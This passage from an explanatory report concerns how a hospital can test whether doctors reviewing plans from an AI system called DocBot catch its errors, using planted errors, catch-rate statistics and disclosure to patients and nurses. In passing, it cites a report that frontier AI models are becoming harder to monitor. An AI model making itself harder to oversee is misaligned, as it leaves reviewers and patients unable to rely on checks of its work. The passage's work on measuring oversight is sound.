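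These were design workshops, and they don't show how many errors people would have caught with fewer answers to check. The experiment with dangerous commands in Claude Code is more direct, since testers refused the commands less often after many other requests. But it doesn't show where a limit should be, and a programmer's limit might not suit a doctor. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most research on oversight either uses artificial checking tasks or is largely theoretical, so a hospital has little to guide it in setting a limit.

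The number of doctors needed is easier to work out. At six minutes per plan, a doctor can review 80 in an eight-hour shift, so 1,000 plans a day would take 13 doctors. At one minute per plan, it would take just over two. A hospital that bought DocBot because it was short of staff will be tempted to allow only one minute.

Asking doctors whether they have enough time won't settle the matter, because people can feel confident while missing errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for reviewing an agent's work. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

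### Planting known errors

The hospital could instead plant errors and count how many its doctors catch. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast this kind of test with a checklist. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have heard of automation bias, but not whether anyone would press the button in time. Testing staff on the job shows whether they would, but it requires expertise and money, and the results may not apply to another hospital.

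*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) sets out a procedure for planting errors to test AI judgement in science, and much of it would work for testing doctors. The tester establishes the right answer independently, keeps a verified copy and then introduces exactly one error. The tester also compares results with and without an explicit instruction to look for errors. If doctors catch 90 of 100 errors when told to look and 70 when not told, they know enough to do the job but aren't paying enough attention.

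Suppose BetterTogether plants 100 errors among its doctors' ordinary work over several months. Software blocks any plan containing a planted error from reaching a patient, whatever the doctor decides. The hospital counts an error as caught only if the doctor ends up with a sound plan, because people often reject a wrong answer without finding the right one. By this measure, the doctors catch 70 of the 100 errors.

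For a catch rate p measured on n errors, the 95 per cent margin of error is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/100) = 0.09

The true catch rate is probably between 61 and 79 per cent. Narrowing the margin of error to five points either way would take about 320 planted errors.

The hospital also needs to know how often doctors spoil good plans. Suppose it follows 300 plans that it has independently verified as sound, and doctors spoil six of them, or 2 per cent. If DocBot is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the catch and spoiling rates together leave 48 wrong plans per 1,000 patients instead of 100, as in the earlier example. The true spoiling rate could be as high as about 4.3 per cent. Even at that rate, and with the lowest plausible catch rate, there would be 78 wrong plans, so the doctors are very likely reducing the number of wrong plans.

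All of this assumes that the planted errors resemble DocBot's real ones. Suppose 50 of the planted errors were wrong doses and 50 were missing tests, and doctors caught 48 of the wrong doses and 22 of the missing tests, or 70 per cent overall. If four in five of DocBot's real errors are missing tests and the rest are wrong doses, doctors would catch only about 54 per cent of its real errors. The hospital can learn the real mix by having specialists independently check a random sample of approved and overridden plans, which would also show how often DocBot is wrong.

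The average catch rate can also hide a weak supervisor. If five doctors each received 20 of the planted errors, each doctor's catch rate would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. That is precise enough to identify a doctor who approves nearly everything, but not to rank the others.

Reviewing the 400 test plans at six minutes each would take 40 hours of doctors' time, and someone would also have to write the errors and verify the answers. Doctors may resent what feels like a trap, so the hospital should tell them that tests will happen, though not when. It could also show them each planted error right after their decision. Sterz and colleagues note that practice with a system's errors can help people recognise them later.

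The result also goes out of date when the hospital updates DocBot or changes the doctors' workload. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models in general are becoming harder to oversee, so a catch rate measured on an older system may overstate the rate for a new one.

### What to tell patients and users

In-Mind warns that patients who hear that a doctor oversees DocBot may expect the doctor to be able to explain a plan that the doctor doesn't understand either, or to change one that the doctor has no authority to change. The hospital should therefore tell patients whether a doctor reads every plan, whether this happens before treatment starts, what the doctor can change, and whom they can ask for an explanation.

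After the audit, BetterTogether could also tell patients that a doctor reviews every plan before treatment, that doctors corrected 70 of 100 planted errors in the latest test, and that about 5 patients in 100 still get a wrong plan. It should add that about 10 in 100 would get a wrong plan from DocBot alone and 20 in 100 from doctors alone, because "5 in 100" sounds alarming without a comparison.

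Users need more detail about the review than patients do. A nurse who carries out the plans should know that the reviewing doctors catch nearly all the wrong doses but fewer than half of the missing tests. If the nurse hears only that a doctor has checked the plan, the nurse may stop looking for either kind of error.

The experiments on medical advice suggest that patients might be less willing to accept DocBot after reading all this, since even a doctor's review didn't make up for the mention of AI. But knowing that a banker had used AI made no clear difference to the German bank's customers. These experiments varied whether people learned about the AI, not how much they learned about the supervisor's work, so they are only indirect evidence about the effect of publishing a catch rate.

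Good figures might even help, as evidence of the AI's accuracy did in the leukaemia and sleep apnoea experiment. Poor figures would presumably put patients off, with good reason if doctors catch only 20 errors in 100.

A hospital with poor figures therefore has good reason to keep them private and advertise only that "a doctor reviews every plan". Hospitals with good figures may do the same if they fear that mentioning errors will scare patients away. Unless a regulator makes every hospital publish its figures, patients can't tell which hospitals' doctors are catching the mistakes.
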